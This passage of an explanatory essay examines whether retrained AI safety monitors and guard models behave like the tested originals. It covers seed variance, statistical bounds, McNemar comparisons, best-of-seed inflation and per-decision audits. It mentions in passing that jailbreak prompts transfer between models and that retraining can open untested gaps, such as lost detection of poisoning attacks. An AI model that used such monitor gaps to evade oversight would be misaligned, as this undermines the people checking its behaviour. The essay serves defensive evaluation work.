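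The proofs are harder to apply because they concern specially designed algorithms, which Eaton and colleagues describe as often impractical. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) treats the shared random string as a model of the training seed, but in neural training, sharing the seed does not cancel differences between two training sets. A developer also cannot run Zhang's algorithm on a neural monitor, because 2,048 weights of 16 bits each would give it 2³²⁷⁶⁸ candidates to consider.

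Existing replicability theory applies most closely to probes. Arora and Zhang (2026), in *Replicable Machine Learning*, study losses that curve upwards in every direction from a single minimum, as a regularised logistic probe's loss does. Finding the minimum and rounding the weights to a grid shared across runs gives a replicable algorithm that runs in reasonable time. Its expected loss exceeds the best possible by about √d/(ρ√n), where d is the number of weights, n is the number of examples and ρ is the allowed probability that two runs produce different weights. With 4,096 weights and ρ = 0.1, getting within 0.1 of the best possible loss takes about 41 million examples, ignoring constants that depend on the regularisation penalty. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces*, give an efficient method for linear classifiers when a wide gap separates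 the two classes. The number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the number of activations. Arora and Zhang also extend their results to neural networks, but only in a regime where very wide networks behave almost like linear models.

Strict replicability also conflicts with learning from rare examples. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) studies rules that depend on whether an odd number of certain features are present. An ordinary exact solver isn't replicable because a single rare example can change its answer. If one case in m is of a rare type, about 37% of training sets of size m contain no cases of that type, so two training sets match on whether they include it only 53% of the time. The replicable algorithm avoids this problem by discarding patterns that too few examples support.

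For a monitor, the discarded pattern might be a new attack that appears only once in the training set. A developer would want the monitor to learn from that example, but a highly replicable algorithm can't produce a monitor whose verdicts depend on an example that another training set could easily lack.

### A monitor that flags nothing

An algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns a monitor that flags nothing is perfectly replicable, but the monitor catches no attacks. The algorithm satisfies the strict, pointwise and approximate definitions with ρ = 0 and doesn't need shared randomness.

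Chase and colleagues note that stability is of little interest without accuracy, so the theorems require both. But a limit on the overall error rate may not exclude a monitor that never flags anything, which is 99% accurate when 1% of transcripts are harmful. At that rate, the limit would have to be 0.2% to guarantee that a monitor catches 80% of attacks. Lowering the limit, α, from 10% to 0.2% multiplies the first term in the formula for pointwise replicability by 2,500.

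Since the theorems hold for every source of data, a developer could instead apply them to a mixture in which half the transcripts are harmful. A monitor that flags nothing would then have an error rate of 50%. A monitor with an error rate of at most 10% on this mixture misses at most 20% of attacks, but it could raise false alarms on up to 20% of harmless transcripts. That is far too many for ordinary traffic, so the developer would need a separate, much stricter limit on false alarms.

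## What testing one trained monitor shows about its replacement

Replicability theory's guarantees don't cover ordinary fine-tuned monitors, so a developer who retrains one has to rely on tests. Suppose a company has tested its monitor for months and now has to retrain it. The company would find it convenient to argue as follows.

1. The old monitor passed the company's safety tests.
2. The replacement comes from the same recipe.
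3. Monitors from the same recipe get nearly the same test results.
4. Therefore, the replacement would pass too.

The argument that a retrained monitor will pass because the old one did depends on the assumption that monitors trained with the same recipe get similar results. People often leave this assumption unstated, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Testing the old monitor is enough to show that one set of weights passes. However thorough the tests are, they can't show how much results vary between training runs, because they cover only one run.

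Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, give an extreme example of such variation, though not in safety monitors. They trained ten small networks, each with a different seed, to recognise handwritten digits. Their accuracy was almost the same, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then used a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image can alter a network's answer. It found a proof for an average of 54.3% of 100 images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst.

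The accuracies are similar partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. Their second task, finding frost in images of Mars, is less convincing. At five of the six sizes of change they tested, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points. With 100 images, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points if the proofs for different images succeed or fail independently.

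Because a proof concerns one specific network, a developer could deploy the network with the most proofs. Le and Cao discuss this option but object that it treats the seed as a setting to tune after testing. The proofs about the tested images still hold, however the developer chose the weights. Choosing this way would probably work for new digit images too, because the networks' results on two halves of the test images had a correlation of at least 0.966. For the frost images, the lowest correlation was 0.311. If the developer retrains the network, the proofs don't apply to the new weights.

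Safety tests of chat models show a milder version of the problem. Chang and colleagues trained 150 models and found that when a prompt reliably got past one model's safeguards, it did the same to another model from the same pretraining run 75% of the time. For a model from a different pretraining run on the same data, the figure was 61%.

### What several passing runs show

A developer can learn about a recipe by training it several times and testing every run. Let q be the probability that a run passes. If the runs are independent, k runs all pass with probability qᵏ. The 95% lower bound on q is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

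q = 0.05^(1/k).

| Runs trained, all passing | Lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If five out of five training runs pass, the training recipe could still fail 45% of the time. If one run fails, the developer needs 92 passes out of 93 runs to show a pass rate of at least 95%.

Few developers can afford 59 training runs of a large guard model, but the test scores contain more information than the passes. Suppose the pass mark is 80 attacks caught out of 100, and five runs catch 90, 91, 89, 90 and 92. The average is 90.4 and the standard deviation is 1.14. If scores are normally distributed, there is a 95% chance that the next run will catch at least

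90.4 − 2.13 × 1.14 × √(1 + 1/5) = 87.7,

where 2.13 comes from the t-distribution for five measurements. That is much more reassuring than a lower bound of 55%, but it depends on the normal distribution. If one run in ten fails badly, five runs will miss the problem 59% of the time and the calculation will be far too optimistic.

Both calculations account only for what varied between the runs. If all five runs used the same base model and training data, the calculations show the effect of changing the seed but not of changing the base model.

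### Measuring the noise before comparing recipes

Bad training runs occasionally happen. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek, not to act as monitors. For several weeks, they trained each version once, varying the data and schedule, and interpreted the differences in accuracy. Then they trained one version three times with LoRA, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the data order. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

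The 7.7-point gap between seeds was larger than every difference the researchers had been interpreting, and they withdrew five conclusions. If they had trained with only the first and third seeds, they would have seen a gap of 0.2 points and might have concluded that the seed hardly mattered.

They also calculated how many runs a fair comparison would need. To detect a true difference Δ between two recipes 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive, each recipe needs about

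n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their estimate of 4.4 points for σ, this gives 11 runs per recipe for their largest difference, 6.3 points, and 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. But three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the 95% interval at 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of runs needed to detect the 6.3-point difference could be anywhere from 3 to 406.

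Some properties varied less. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the weak run scored 35.6 on logic questions, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 for the others, and it failed to answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3%. A monitor might likewise get worse at detecting one kind of harm after retraining while its other results stay the same, so a developer should estimate the noise separately for each kind of harm.

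### What papers on guard models report

Some developers of guard models train with several seeds. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes ARBITER, a research model that considers why a prompt might be safe and why it might be unsafe before giving a verdict. Its developers trained each version with three seeds. For classifying prompts, the standard deviation of the F1 score was between 0.10 and 1.08 points, depending on the training and test data. It reached 2.32 points on a second task, which the paper calls explainability classification. The paper concludes that ARBITER is stable across seeds. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) draws the same conclusion about a faster model, LR-GUARD, using the same three seeds.

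These results show that the models' overall performance was fairly steady, but that is compatible with many flipped verdicts. By the formula that Jordan used for image classifiers, if two runs disagree on 10% of 2,000 prompts and their mistakes are independent, accuracy has a standard deviation of only

√(0.10 / (2 × 2,000)) = 0.5 percentage points.

F1 behaves somewhat differently from accuracy, but the same kind of cancellation occurs. The standard deviations are also uncertain, because each comes from three runs. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured standard deviation of 0.20 points is compatible with a true one from 0.10 to 1.26.

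A standard deviation over several seeds measures the effect of retraining only if the seeds changed the training. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports such figures for many guard models, including 5.70 points for Llama Guard 3 and 18.59 for WildGuard on one test. But the same table includes GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model that outsiders can't train from scratch, so the seeds almost certainly affected only how the researchers ran the tests.

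### Testing the replacement itself

The simplest way to learn how a replacement monitor will behave is to test it directly, and a company should always do so. It then doesn't have to infer the replacement's behavior on anything the test covers. But much of what the company knows about the old monitor may come from sources other than that test.

Rare harms are the clearest case. If one in 200 attacks is of a certain kind, a random test set of 100 attacks has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. The company may know from experience that the old monitor catches this kind of attack, but a test set with no example can't show whether the new one does. Even if the test set contains ten examples and the new monitor catches them all, this shows only that it catches at least 74% of such attacks, because the table of lower bounds applies to test cases as well as to training runs.

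Some evidence also takes too much work to collect again. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes classifiers tested in thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people try to get past a system's safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the developers reduced false alarms by adding the kinds of harmless request that an earlier version had blocked too often to the training data and retraining. Each such retraining produces new weights that the earlier red-teaming did not test. A company can replay the recorded attacks against the new monitor, but the red-teamers were looking for weaknesses in the old one, so a replay won't find weaknesses that only the new monitor has.

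A test set built from the old monitor's known failures has a different flaw, which is that it makes almost any replacement look better. If a company tested the second run in Bahri and Jiang's phishing experiment only on the first run's mistakes, it would think retraining had fixed 29% of the monitor's problems. The test would miss the new mistakes the second run made.

### Comparing the old and new monitors

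A fair comparison first sets each monitor's threshold so that both have the same false-alarm rate. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.90, the old monitor catches 425 of 500 attacks and flags 1% of harmless transcripts, while the new one catches 440 attacks and flags 2.2% of harmless transcripts. The new monitor may be no better at recognising attacks, because its scores may be higher on harmless transcripts as well as attacks.

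To reset the threshold, the developer runs the new monitor on harmless transcripts that were not used in training, sorts the scores, and chooses the threshold that only the top 1% exceed. Suppose this is 0.94. With 9,900 harmless transcripts, 99 score above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points in either direction. The developer should then check the rate on other harmless transcripts. At the new threshold, the verdicts on the 500 attacks are:

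| | New monitor flags | New monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor flags | 380 | 45 | 425 |
| Old monitor misses | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Total | 405 | 95 | 500 |

The new monitor now catches 20 fewer attacks. McNemar's test, a statistical test from 1947, shows whether chance could explain a difference of this size. It uses only the 70 attacks on which the monitors disagree. If both monitors were equally good at catching attacks, each of those disagreements would be like a fair coin flip, so we would expect about 35 in each direction. Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using h2oml* (2025) gives the formula as

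χ² = (n₀₁ − n₁₀)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀),

where n₀₁ and n₁₀ are the numbers of disagreements in each direction. Here it equals (45 − 25)²/70, or 5.7. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the new monitor is probably worse at catching attacks like these. When there are only a few disagreements, the developer should calculate the coin-flip probability exactly.

Both monitors saw the same attacks, so it would be a mistake to compare their catch rates of 85% and 81% with a test meant for two separate groups of attacks. Because that test ignores the overlap, it gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is not significant. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) found that the test can also report differences that don't exist.

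McNemar's test measures only the net change in detections, so 200 lost detections and 200 new ones would give a result of zero. A result that isn't significant also doesn't show that the monitors are equally good. With a fifth as many attacks, and 9 detections lost and 5 gained, χ² is only 1.1, but the catch rate could still have dropped by as much as 11 percentage points.

The test also compares two sets of weights rather than the training procedures that produced them. Dietterich recommends McNemar's test when a developer can train only once. When ten training runs are possible, he prefers the 5×2 cv test, which splits the data in half five times and trains on each half in turn, so that it also measures the effect of the training set. Nadeau and Bengio similarly complain that most significance tests ignore variation due to the training set.

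*Phantom Gains* (2026) shows how a comparison can change direction with the seed. It counts the problems that language models gain and lose through self-improvement training. With one majority-voting method, the first seed gained 20 problems and lost 11, the second gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24. A researcher who used only the first seed would have thought that the method helped. None of the three differences is significant by McNemar's test, so even the first result was weak evidence.

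The developer should read the 45 lost detections separately from the 25 new ones, because the counts don't show how serious the cases are. If 18 of the lost detections concern poisoning and none of the new ones do, the new monitor has a gap that doesn't appear in the overall catch rate. Training another monitor with the new recipe would help show whether the gap arose by chance. The new false alarms need the same review, because the two monitors may flag different people even though both flag 1% of harmless transcripts.

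### When the old monitor was the best of many runs

Developers sometimes train a monitor with many seeds and deploy the one with the highest score. That score overestimates that monitor's performance, and it overestimates the performance of the next training run by even more.

In the earlier example, two runs disagree 30% of the time on 100 attacks. If all runs are equally good, their measured catch rates vary by chance with the choice of test attacks, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 6 points here. If the training recipe catches 80% of attacks, the highest-scoring of ten runs would therefore appear to catch 86% but would catch only 80% of new attacks.

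If the runs really do differ, the top-scoring run will keep some of its advantage. For example, if their true catch rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten would score about 6.7 points above average on the test and about 1.4 points above on new attacks.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured this inflation on 2,047 tabular datasets, none of which involved monitors. Picking the best of ten seeds raised the reported AUC by 0.045 on average in one experiment but by only 0.016 in another that used random forests (groups of decision trees), so the size of the effect is uncertain. With the random forests, the inflation grew from 0.012 with five seeds to 0.026 with 100. Logistic regression showed no inflation because every seed gave the same model. The choice of seed likewise makes no difference to a regularised logistic probe trained to full convergence.

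Roth concludes that the inflation vanishes by 5,000 rows of data. It fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000, well below the roughly 0.037 that the usual square-root rule would predict. The larger sizes also used fewer datasets, which may explain some of the drop. For monitors, the number of harmful examples probably matters more than the total. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of game-playing agents, notes that the bias grows with shorter tests, more candidates and more variable performance.

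The gap between the best and worst seeds can be misleading in the same way. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports a gap of nearly 2 percentage points in accuracy across 10,000 seeds of an image classifier. Among 10,000 normally distributed results, the highest and lowest are about 7.7 standard deviations apart, so a typical seed was only about a quarter of a point from the average.

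A developer can reasonably pick the best seed on one set of cases and report the resulting monitor's score on another, as long as the claim is only about that monitor. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that someone who wants the best possible single model should optimise the seed like any other setting. Le and Cao's objection to tuning the seed is stronger when the developer makes a claim about the recipe. For such claims, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, study ways to estimate the best score a developer should expect from a given number of runs.

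If the old monitor was the best of 20 runs with different seeds and the company trains its replacement only once, the replacement will probably score lower even though nothing else has changed. To repeat the recipe, the company would have to train 20 runs again and choose the best in the same way.

### Auditing single decisions

A company may also want to know which of its monitor's decisions are likely to survive retraining. In September 2026, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, proposed a score for each decision that uses several training runs. Let fₖ(x) be the probability that run k gives for case x, and f̄(x) the average over the runs. The score is

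c(x) = |f̄(x) − ½| − average of |fₖ(x) − fₖ(v)|,

where v is a slightly altered copy of the case's embedding, and the second average covers all runs and many such copies. The score is high when the average probability is far from one half and small changes to the input hardly affect it. Decisions with low scores go to human review. (One passage in the paper states the rule backwards, but its algorithm sends low scores to review.)

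Suppose three runs give a transcript probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The average is 0.8, which is 0.3 above one half. If the small changes move the probabilities by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. If they move them by 0.20, the score is 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.2, the company would accept the decision in the first case and review it in the second.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, paraphrases and tables about income and bank customers, with 100 fine-tuned models per task, none of them a safety monitor. On the paraphrase task, about 40% of a single BERT model's mistakes escaped review, compared with about 25% with three models and about 15% with all 100. The models shared the remaining mistakes and made them confidently, which is the usual weakness of relying on agreement.

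Banerjee and colleagues allowed the share of cases sent to people for review to exceed the error rate by up to 15 percentage points. The combined BERT models were wrong on about 17% of paraphrases, so people might have had to review up to 32% of all cases. Under the same rule, a monitor with a 1% error rate could send 16% of its traffic to reviewers, so a company would need a much stricter limit.

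For a monitor with a high threshold, such as 0.975, the developer should also replace the ½ in the formula with that threshold. But a flagged case can then be at most 0.025 above the threshold, so every flag would get a low score and go to review. Measuring the distances in log-odds, which spread out probabilities near 1, would avoid this. The audit also requires 1,010 scores for a single decision if monitors from ten training runs each score the case and 100 altered copies. That might be practical for a probe, but with a large guard model a company would probably have to reserve the audit for serious decisions, such as suspending an account.
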